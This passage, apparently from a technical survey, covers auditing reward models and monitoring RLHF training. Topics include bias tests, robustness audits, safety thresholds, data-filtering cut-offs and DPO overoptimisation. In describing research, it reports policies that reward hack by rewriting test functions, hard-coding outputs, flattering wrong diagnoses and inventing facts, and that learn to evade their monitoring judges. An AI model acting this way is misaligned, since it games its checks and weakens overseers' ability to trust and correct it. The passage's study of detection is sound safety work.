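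The models' rankings also differed from those of visitors to a website where people choose between pairs of items taken from Wikipedia. Across about 7,500 items, the rank correlation between a model and the visitors averaged only 0.29. "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the visitors and 6,591st on average for the models. The visitors weren't a representative sample, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to sampling. An auditor could find it without already suspecting it, because the ranking covers every item.

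Scoring every possible answer is feasible only for answers of a token or two. For longer ones, the researchers adapted a method from attacks on chatbots, which uses the gradient of the score to find token swaps that should raise it. On the small Gemma model, the best single token scored 4.56, while the search found a three-token answer ("LIFE." with some formatting marks) that scored 9.45. Many of the longer results were ungrammatical. A policy under a KL penalty might never write such strings, and the researchers say they don't know how these scores would affect a policy in training.

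*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, traced part of the difference to the base models. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about freedom and achievement, and those built on Gemma favoured words about love and friendship, even when trained on identical data. The researchers also ranked tokens without a reward model, by the difference between the log-probabilities that two language models gave each token. The raw differences were largest for junk tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted each difference by the token's average probability under the two models. In the weighted ranking for Llama over Gemma, "Freedom" came first and "Love" second from last. Auditors can use this method as a partial substitute when no reward model exists, but they can learn little from it about responses that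 both models rarely produce.

### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing a reward model's average scores for positive and negative responses can give a misleading estimate of how much it rewards a positive tone, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. If the negative responses also contain more typos, the difference in averages includes the effect of the typos, so a model whose scores don't depend on tone can appear to reward a positive tone heavily.

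A better test changes only the tone of one response. Language models can do the rewriting, but they also make unrequested changes. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos. Suppose a positive response with typos scores 3, and GPT-4o's negative version, with the typos corrected, also scores 3. The corrections could be hiding an effect of tone, so Reber and colleagues have the model rewrite the negative version back into a positive one. If this second rewrite scores 4, tone is worth one point, because neither rewrite has typos.

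The correction works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect. The method needs only the margin between two responses to the same prompt, and Reber and colleagues note that it extends to models that return a relative preference.

### A keyword test that four reward models passed

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, ran this kind of test on a reward model they had reason to think was biased. They had trained a policy, based on Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a prompt contained "can you", it tended to write either a good answer that kept needlessly mentioning "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the policy's responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became the winner and loser in the training data.

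Only the winning response mentioned AI in 41.2% of these pairs, and only the losing response did in 0.12%. Yet when two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The labels record only which response won, so a reward model trained on them can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of the keyword.

The test used 1,000 prompts that were not in the training data. GPT-4.1-mini wrote two responses to each, with instructions to make them the same except that one should mention AI often. The reward model scored responses with the keyword 5.84 on average and those without it 5.23. The response with the keyword scored higher in 76.9% of pairs.

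Because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, only the difference of 0.61 is informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a 65% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The test therefore needs only such differences, and an auditor could run it on a preference model. Hahm and colleagues also ran it on a policy trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reward scores inferred from the policy's probabilities favoured the keyword in 74.4% of pairs.

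A threshold of half is probably too lenient a test for bias here. Forcing "AI" into an answer about cooking is likely to make the answer a little worse, so an unbiased model should prefer the response with the keyword less than half the time. Four reward models from other developers, which had never seen the tampered data, preferred it in 13 to 30% of pairs and so passed the test. The researchers then used these models for best-of-N sampling from the tampering policy, and the share of selected responses that mentioned AI still rose as N grew.

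| Reward model | Test pairs won with "AI" | Mean score in test, with / without "AI" | Mean score in best-of-N, with / without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | 3.18 / 7.70 | −6.34 / −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.07 / −0.04 | −0.10 / −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 8.96 / 10.53 | 6.43 / −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.75 / 3.11 | 2.44 / 1.42 |

In the test, which kept quality roughly equal, the keyword lowered a response's score from Skywork-Reward by about 4.5 points. But the policy's own responses with the keyword were much better than those without it and scored about 31 points higher, so their advantage in quality must have far outweighed the penalty. Rewarding quality therefore also selected for the keyword.

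Further experiments support this explanation. Hahm and colleagues trained one policy whose answers with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, and the share mentioning AI still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as N went from 1 to 16. The share did not rise with a policy whose answers were about equally good with or without the keyword.

The keyword test correctly measured how the word affected the four models' scores. To predict what training will amplify, an auditor also needs to score the policy's own responses with and without the feature. Reber and colleagues reject the simple difference in average scores as a measure of a reward model's preferences, but it is useful here because best-of-N selects whole responses, including any features that happen to correlate with quality. An auditor could make the same check with a preference model by comparing the policy's responses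 with and without the keyword for each prompt.

### Choosing what to test

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind in a training pipeline. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, and its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI compared training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

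OpenAI removed that reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also showed the habit. The comparison was simple, but it depended on users and employees first noticing the goblins. An auditor who tests one feature at a time needs a list of features, and most such lists consist of known problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that known biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five high-quality reward models. They also found newer ones, such as a preference for the style of particular language models.

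Language models can help extend the list. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used one to repeatedly propose and refine descriptions of possible biases. This recovered known biases and found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 response pairs, then used tests on altered responses to narrow them to six possible routes to reward hacking. It then added each flaw to rejected responses and retrained reward models on the resulting pairs, which made the models more robust to these flaws.

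### Measuring lost confidence

A reward model that prefers the right response on clean test data may become less confident when the prompt contains a typo. Accuracy misses this if the right response still wins. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures the model's confidence, defined as the Bradley-Terry probability that the response known to be better will win. If a typo reduces this from 0.95 to 0.55, accuracy is unchanged but confidence falls by 0.40. The audit makes the same kind of change to every pair in a test set and records each fall in confidence, counting a rise as a negative fall. The effect size is the mean fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls.

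The audit then checks whether chance could explain the result. If the change had no systematic effect, each pair's confidence would be as likely to rise as to fall by a given amount. The program flips the sign of each recorded fall at random, recomputes the test statistic (the effect size times the square root of the number of pairs), and repeats this B times. If c of the recomputed statistics are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). With 999 repetitions and four such statistics, it is 0.005. Because the audit tests ten kinds of change, it also corrects for the false alarms that many tests produce. A model fails if the fall is statistically significant and its effect size exceeds a tolerance that the auditor chooses.

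Five of the changes alter the prompt by adding quotation marks, odd spacing, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link or typos. The other five alter the responses by making them longer, adding Markdown formatting, replacing words with synonyms, putting them in another language, or putting them in another language with extra structure.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 models on chat data. They write that 21 failed on both prompt and response changes, but their detailed results show significant falls in confidence under both kinds of change for only 15 models, and under at least one kind for 22. Changing the responses had more effect. Translating them significantly reduced the confidence of 22 models, and substituting synonyms significantly reduced that of 20. The researchers suspect the models rely more on surface wording than on meaning. That seems plausible, but a translation or a clumsy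 synonym can also change a response's quality, in which case some loss of confidence would be correct.

To test whether the audit predicts training results, they chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models. They used each one to train two policies, one on clean data and one on data with the same sorts of changes as in the audit, and GPT-5 judged which policy gave better answers. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against its clean counterpart (rank correlation −0.881). This correlation is strong for ten models, but choosing models from the two ends of the scale tends to raise it, and the training conditions closely matched the audit.

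Reward Auditor uses only the margin between two responses, so it works on preference models with no change to the statistics. The 26 models included language models that generate a preference label instead of a score. But the auditor must know which response is better, and the audit can find only weaknesses to the changes on its list.

### Training a Hacker and an Auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a policy, the Hacker, to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model by writing responses that score highly. A second network, the Auditor, learns to recognise responses that score highly for the wrong reasons. It takes the activations in the reward model's last internal layer as input and returns a probability A that the response is genuinely good.

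The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus λ log A, where A is the Auditor's rating of the response, minus the usual penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. At the paper's setting of λ = 0.5, a response rated 0.2 loses about 0.8 points. The Hacker therefore has to find exploits that also get past the Auditor, which then trains on them.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its good examples are preferred responses from the original data that also do well on a separate measure of the task. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good as well, so the researchers select its bad examples with a formula:

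S = (1 − C) × G

G is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by how far the preferred one outscores the rejected one. C is close to 1 if the reward model's activations change in the same direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's as from the rejected response to the preferred one. Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4. Then G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.2, and the Hacker's response may simply be very good. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6, which suggests that the response scored highly for different reasons than the preferred one did.

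Beigi and colleagues tested the trained Auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all chosen for their high rewards. The reward model's average scores were therefore almost the same, 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The Auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21, so the reward model's activations contained information about exploitation that its score did not.

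The researchers then froze the Auditor and used it in ordinary training, multiplying each response's score by A^γ to get its reward. With γ = 2, a response rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its score and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible code tests by tricks such as hard-coding the outputs.

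| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO with the original reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO after retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Helpfulness in the sycophancy experiment fell only slightly, from 79.2 with ordinary PPO to 78.6 with the Auditor. Detection transferred fairly well between sycophancy and excessive length, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but poorly to or from code gaming, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62. Using an auditor would still require knowing roughly what kind of exploit to expect.

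This method depends on single responses much more than the keyword test or Reward Auditor does. G uses only differences between scores, which a preference model could supply. But C and the Auditor, like the outlier test of Miao and colleagues, need a separate representation of each response. Multiplying the reward by A^γ also requires a meaningful zero. For example, multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 raises it to −0.08, which rewards the exploit. Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero, so developers have to rescale them before using the Auditor this way.

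Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures that come from the preference data itself. The tampered data of Hahm and colleagues are a clear example. Many of the preferred responses in that data are good answers that mention "AI", so they would pass the separate quality check and enter the Auditor's training as genuine. The Auditor would probably learn to accept the keyword.

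## Cut-offs for filtering and monitoring

Developers use score cut-offs to discard weak training examples, to switch a policy to a safety objective when a response looks dangerous, and to flag outputs for review.

### The safety threshold in Llama 2

Meta built a cut-off into the reward for its chat model Llama 2. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, Meta trained two scalar reward models on comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During reinforcement learning with PPO, each response received one of the two scores:

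reward = safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or the safety score was below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

If the safety model recognised a dangerous answer to an ordinary-looking prompt, the answer's helpfulness therefore couldn't make up for the danger. Meta passed the raw scores through σ, so the scores in this rule run from 0 to 1, and 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of about −1.7.

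On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 (the share of flagged responses that were unsafe) and a recall of 0.55 (the share of unsafe responses that were flagged). For every 100 unsafe responses in the set, the threshold caught 55 and also flagged about 7 safe ones. On untagged prompts, an unsafe response that the threshold missed would have earned the helpfulness reward.

Precision and recall require labels showing which responses are unsafe, and comparisons alone don't supply them. Meta asked three annotators to rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that the reward scores agreed well with the ratings. The team concluded that it could use the score as a pointwise measure even though the training data were pairwise comparisons. This agreement is reasonable evidence for Meta's own prompts, but the training method doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

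### Filtering training data

Recent pipelines often use a round number as the cut-off for filtering training data. *TableGPT-R1* (2025) describes a model for reasoning about tables, whose developers kept only examples with a reference answer that scored at least 0.7 out of 1. For *FineInstructions* (2026), a small judge model rated synthetic questions and answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those rated 4 or higher.

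*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, requires the chosen response in each preference pair to reach a threshold and the rejected one to fall below it. At the example setting of 0.7, a pair scoring 0.9 and 0.75 fails because both responses are good and the contrast is weak. A pair scoring 0.6 and 0.2 has strong contrast but fails because even the better response isn't good enough. A preference model could detect the weak contrast in the first pair, but not the low quality of the second.

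Some filters use only the difference between two scores. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to put another model's internal activations into words, sampled eight candidates per input and paired the best with the worst. Its main set-ups kept a pair only if the scores differed by more than 0.2. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change which pairs this filter keeps, and a preference model could apply a similar rule to its margins. However, the rule can keep a pair in which both answers are poor.

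A fixed cut-off can also change the mix of tasks in a dataset. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) examined reward scores for Tulu, a collection of chat training data, and found that a threshold of 0 or 1 would leave mostly maths and coding. Scores for information seeking, reasoning and data analysis lay closer to zero. The scores don't show whether the answers to those questions are worse or the reward model places different tasks at different levels.

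Filtering discards information about the responses that pass, because with a cut-off of 0.5, a score of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. In *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026), that cut-off kept 204,181 of 357,300 generated samples, or 57.1%. Training on these with equal weights did worse on every reported benchmark than weighting samples by their reward.

### Monitoring a policy during training

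A policy can learn to get around a cut-off used during reinforcement learning. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a policy, Qwen3-4B, in three environments with known loopholes. In the coding environment, the policy could redefine the function that ran the tests. In the medical one, it earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it wrote short biographies, and the reward gave double weight to the number of facts, which encouraged it to invent them.

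A judge scored each response for reward hacking from 0, for a genuine attempt, to 10, for a response aimed entirely at manipulating the evaluation. The judge's instructions described reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole. Wong and colleagues used labelled responses to choose a separate threshold for each judge and environment, because the judges used different parts of the scale. Each threshold was chosen to flag at most 5% of the honest responses. The table gives results for judges that answered without written reasoning.

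| Environment | Judge | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Qwen3 235B | 3 | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| Coding | Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 87.1% | 4.7% |
| Coding | GLM 5.1 | 4 | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| Coding | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | 84.2% | 11.1% |
| Medical | Qwen3 235B | 7 | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| Biography | Qwen3 235B | 10 | 29.4% | 25.4% |

The same judge needed thresholds of 3, 7 and 10 in the three environments. In two cases, even the highest possible threshold flagged far more than 5% of honest responses.

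In the coding environment, the researchers first subtracted 3 points from every flagged response, the same amount that a correct solution earned. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, possibly because hacking had a slightly higher expected reward than an honest attempt even before the policy learned to evade the judge. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for code that compiled. If the Qwen judge caught 67.3% of hacks, a hack was worth 3.5 − 3 × 0.673, or about 1.48 points on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and was wrongly penalized about 3.5% of the time, so it was worth 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 3 × 0.035, or about 1.45 points.

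The policy then learned to evade the Qwen judge. With this judge, 29% of hacks came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and these hacks were slightly more likely to get past the judge. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same responses, accuracy fell by 30 to 34% for three other judges that the policy had never trained against, so a second judge would have been a weak check on the first.

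Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. These did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern for a policy to learn. A judge's recall before training is therefore a poor guide to its performance under optimisation. Wang's judges, with a threshold fixed at step 0, lost accuracy in a similar way.

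The researchers had more success in the other two environments after they lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones and used a stronger judge. Compared with unmonitored training, the rate of hacking fell by 23.2 percentage points in the medical environment, to the level of training without the loophole, and by 86.2 points in the biography environment. A checker found support for 32% of the factual claims in the biographies, up from 11% in unmonitored training but below the 49% in training without the loophole.

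They also tested probes, small networks that detect hacking from the policy's internal activations. In the medical environment, the first probe threshold caught 18% of hacks and flagged 10.4% of honest responses. A lower threshold caught 75% of hacks but flagged 48.1% of honest responses. Combining the lower threshold with easier problems, and dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, reduced hacking by 22.4 points. Discarding almost half of the honest responses during training may waste little more than some computing time, but the same threshold would be useless for choosing which outputs to send to human reviewers.

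### The same cut-off on two prompts

A single cut-off for all prompts assumes that a given score means the same thing on each of them. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley-Terry scores means that this may be false. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to a good and a bad answer on two prompts:

| Prompt | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5.0 | 3.5 |

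Each answer to prompt B scores 3 points higher than the corresponding answer to prompt A. On both prompts the good answer scores 1.5 more than the bad one, so the model predicts that the good answer wins with probability 0.82, and the training loss is 0.20. A cut-off of 3 rejects A's good answer and keeps B's bad one. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because any value that keeps A's good answer, at 2.0, also keeps B's bad one, at 3.5.

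*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a calibration layer, which converts scores to probabilities, for uses such as blocking unsafe outputs. Developers could label a sample of responses as acceptable or unacceptable, fit a curve that gives the share of acceptable responses at each score, and then choose a cut-off with a known average error rate. But a single rising curve for all prompts keeps the scores in the same order, so B's bad answer would still score higher than A's good one. The calibration therefore also has to account for the prompt. Separate thresholds for each environment, like those of Wong and colleagues, are a crude way to do this.

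Developers could also ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that such comparisons are compatible with the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator who preferred A's good answer to B's bad one would contradict the scores of 2.0 and 3.5, and training on that preference would bring the two scales closer together. If scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, answers to different prompts also differ more on average, which makes the better one easier to identify. But it is hard to define "better" when one answer is a poem and the other explains a tax form.

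A more direct repair lets annotators reject every answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat rejection as an extra option with a score of zero. If two answers score R₁ and R₂, the model gives the probability of choosing the first as

e^(R₁) / (1 + e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

The 1 in the denominator represents rejection. If two answers score 1 and −1, annotators would choose the first about 67% of the time, the second 9%, and neither 24%. Adding a constant to both scores now changes these probabilities. A score above zero means that annotators would choose the answer over rejection more often than not, so zero is a natural cut-off on every prompt.

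Even a meaningful zero becomes too lenient a cut-off when a system picks the best of many candidates, because the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a bad one scores too high by luck. Rho and Lee trained a small model to continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as a simulated annotator. Across 1,000 test prompts, the system accepted 104 unacceptable responses with one candidate and 210 with 32, even though average quality improved.

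They therefore raised the threshold with the number of candidates N. From responses to hard prompts, they estimated F(t), the share of scores at or below t, and chose the threshold τ so that

F(τ)^N = F(0)

With this threshold, N candidates for a hard prompt are as likely to all fail as a single candidate is to fail at a threshold of zero. For example, if 90% of single responses score below zero, the threshold for 32 candidates is the score that 99.67% of responses fall below.

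The system generated the 32 candidates in two batches of 16, stopped early if one passed, and could decline to answer if none did. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while mean quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The test was small, and its simulated annotator followed the assumed choice model exactly. Real annotators may be less consistent about what they reject.

### Anchors

With a preference model, a developer can set a cut-off on the anchor win rate. Suppose the reward model above would score the reference answer at 1.0 for prompt A and 4.0 for prompt B. The good answers then beat their references with probability 0.73 and the bad ones with probability 0.38, so a cut-off of 0.6 keeps both good answers and rejects both bad ones.

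The anchor cancels the arbitrary constant, but the cut-off now depends on the quality of the reference. If B's reference were worse and scored 3.0, the bad answer would beat it with probability 0.62 and pass.

Even with good references, inconsistent preferences also make a model's rank depend on the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in a pair of lists.

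The models' win rates also didn't fit a single set of scores. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.72 against Claude-3-Opus and GPT-4o had 0.68. A cut-off of 0.70 against Claude-3-Opus would therefore pass GPT-4-Turbo and fail GPT-4o, even though the two were evenly matched head to head.

Xu and colleagues took groups of three models and used the Bradley-Terry model to predict the win rate between each pair from the other two win rates. They then measured how far the judge's preferences departed from these predictions. The departures were largest when the three models were of similar quality. This is a problem for a cut-off, because the judge's consistency matters most for responses close to it.

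Changing the judge's instructions helped little. A checklist slightly reduced inconsistency, and asking for written reasoning reduced position bias but made preferences less consistent. Allowing ties worsened both position bias and inconsistency.

### Tournaments

A tournament compares the candidates with each other instead of with the fixed reference. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tournaments to reward agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning. For each query, the policy wrote eight responses, and a judge compared them in pairs, reading each pair in both orders. The table shows how many comparisons each format needs and the resulting policy's average win rate against reference answers on a travel-planning benchmark. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate was 16.4%.

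| Format | Comparisons for 8 responses | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Each response against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The Swiss system pairs responses with the same win-loss record in each round. The seeded format first compares every response with an anchor, the answer the policy gives when it always picks its most probable next token. It then uses the results to keep strong responses apart in the early rounds. The seeded format performed almost as well as comparing every pair, with half as many comparisons.

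These rankings work well as a training signal but can't be used to set a quality cut-off. Zhang and colleagues number the ranks from 0 for the best response to N − 1 for the worst, and set the reward to 1 − rank/(N − 1). With eight responses, the rewards are always 1, 0.86, 0.71 and so on down to 0. A cut-off of 0.7 therefore keeps three of the eight, whether all of them are excellent or all are dangerous.

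Their judge gives each response a quality score within a comparison, but the reward uses only the final ranks. An overseer could log those scores and look for groups in which every response scores badly. The scores may still depend on the other responses in the comparison, so the overseer would need to check them against absolute labels.

### When both answers are unacceptable

A forced comparison produces a winner even if neither answer is fit to use. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well winning reflects safety in medicine. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries compared answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and cast 26,804 votes. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative rating meant a clinically significant problem.

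The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a negative harmlessness rating 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for DeepSeek-Chat, the next two most preferred. The clinicians didn't test every model on the same cases, so these figures don't show which model is safest. Preference strength and harmlessness failures are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06) across the 12 models with published figures, although the paper reports −0.61.

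The comparisons with ratings for both answers are better evidence, because the same clinician voted and rated. The winner was no better on harmlessness than the loser in 46.0% of 5,162 such votes, but it was worse in only 4.0%. The other 42% were ties, many of which may have been between two safe answers. On accuracy, the winner was no better in 39.0% of votes and worse in 2.1%. Clinicians rarely voted against their own safety ratings, but their votes often carried no information about safety.

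Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. A developer who replaced safety ratings with a win-rate cut-off would therefore be selecting partly for presentation.

Clinicians found a significant problem with harmlessness or accuracy in 89.9% of the models' answers about electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. If two answers to the same case failed independently at that rate, both would fail about 81% of the time. Failures on a hard case probably tend to occur together, which would make the true share higher. A pairwise vote would still produce a winner even when both answers failed, and an anchor drawn from the same models would usually be a failed answer.

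Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. If the losing answer has a higher rating for harmlessness or accuracy, they reverse the vote, then fit Bradley-Terry scores to the corrected results. Several of the more cautious models rose in the new ranking. But reversing a vote between two dangerous answers only changes which one wins. To reject both, a developer would have to apply a cut-off to the ratings themselves.

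## Direct preference optimisation: overoptimisation with an implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without first training a reward model. Overseers therefore have no frozen reward model to audit and no reward curve to plot. But the policy's probabilities define a score, called the implicit reward, for every response.

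### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. A larger β makes drift more costly. For any reward function r, the best policy under this objective has a known form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to response y. Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the policy's probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

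r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The term β log Z is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the ordinary reward-model loss, with w for the winner and l for the loser:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)])

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without using reinforcement learning or generating new responses. The implicit reward of a response is β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

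Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the winner's log-probability by 5 nats and lowers the loser's by 5. Their implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. The loss is also 0.31 if the winner's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the loser's by 20, because the implicit rewards are then −1 and −2. The policy is then about 22,000 times less likely than the reference policy to write the winner, and the lost probability has gone to other responses, which may be better or worse than both.

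### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO soon came up in an online discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI. One participant wrote that DPO should completely resolve the worry about policies exploiting a reward model, because it doesn't optimise against one. Another suspected that reward hacking had gone from an explicit problem to an implicit one, since DPO is derived from the same objective as RLHF. The second participant had not yet read the DPO paper closely, and suggested testing this hunch the way Gao and colleagues had tested reward models.

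Such a test needs a measure to plot in place of the proxy score. The average implicit reward of the policy's own responses is a poor substitute because, by definition, it equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. It therefore rises as the policy drifts, whether the responses get better or worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and a larger team therefore plotted quality against KL divergence. They compared DPO with two related methods, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three use the implicit reward margin between winner and loser, written m here, but in different losses:

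| Method | Loss | Effect of a growing margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | The loss keeps falling, more and more slowly |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | The loss is lowest at a margin of 1 and then rises |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | The loss is zero from a margin of 1 onwards |

The policies were Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The team first trained them to imitate good summaries of Reddit posts, then trained them with each method for one pass over 92,000 pairs of summaries. The team tried seven values of β for each method and model size, for a total of 63 combinations. A lower β allowed the policy to drift further.

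The gold measure was the policy's win rate against the dataset summaries, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. For each of 256 held-out posts, the model compared the two summaries, presented in random order. With 256 posts, the win rate had a sampling error of about three percentage points.

For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Policies with a wide KL budget did best after only about 25% of the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept increasing. The 1-billion-parameter policies drifted furthest and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference than the other methods did, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimisation. DPO and SLiC showed a similar rise and fall with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and a dataset of conversations.

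Length was part of the problem, because DPO is known to amplify a preference for long answers in its training data. Adding a length penalty changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the smallest policies and for those with tight KL budgets. The team hypothesises that a policy with little capacity to change relies on the simplest features in the data.

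Developers could not have detected the decline from any of the statistics they normally log during DPO training. For DPO and SLiC, implicit reward accuracy (the share of comparisons in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward) had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within each model size. The training loss was no more informative.

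The average implicit reward of the preferred summaries was also hard to interpret. The reference policy had learned to imitate those summaries, so moving away from it tended to make them less likely. As their likelihood fell, the win rate first improved and then declined.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same in larger models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A wider gap between the log-probabilities of better and worse answers did not reliably mean better output, and very wide gaps often came with worse output. They propose two warning signs that can be computed from the policy alone, using the ten tokens it rates most likely to come next. The first is a fall in the entropy of those ten probabilities, which means that probability is concentrating on a few of the tokens. The second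 is a fall in their total, which means that the policy is producing unlikely tokens more often.

These experiments largely support the 2023 hunch. However, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold measures were themselves learned evaluators, GPT-4 Turbo in one case and a reward model in the other.

### Why the loss allows it

A reward model can wrongly give a high score to an unfamiliar response, but the policy can't exploit the error until it samples that response. In DPO, the same weights define the implicit reward and the policy, so an error in the implicit reward for an unfamiliar response already changes how often the policy produces it.

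The training data also determine those numbers only very loosely. The 2024 paper gives an example with three possible responses, where one annotator prefers y1 to y2 and another prefers the reverse. If the reference policy gives y1 and y2 equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives them 49% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and produces y3 the other 98% of the time, although no annotator saw y3.

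The team then trained a small network to choose paths through a branching tree, using a single comparison between two paths. Under all three losses, the trained network gave substantial probability to paths that were not in the data. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability quite differently, as expected if many solutions fit the data equally well.

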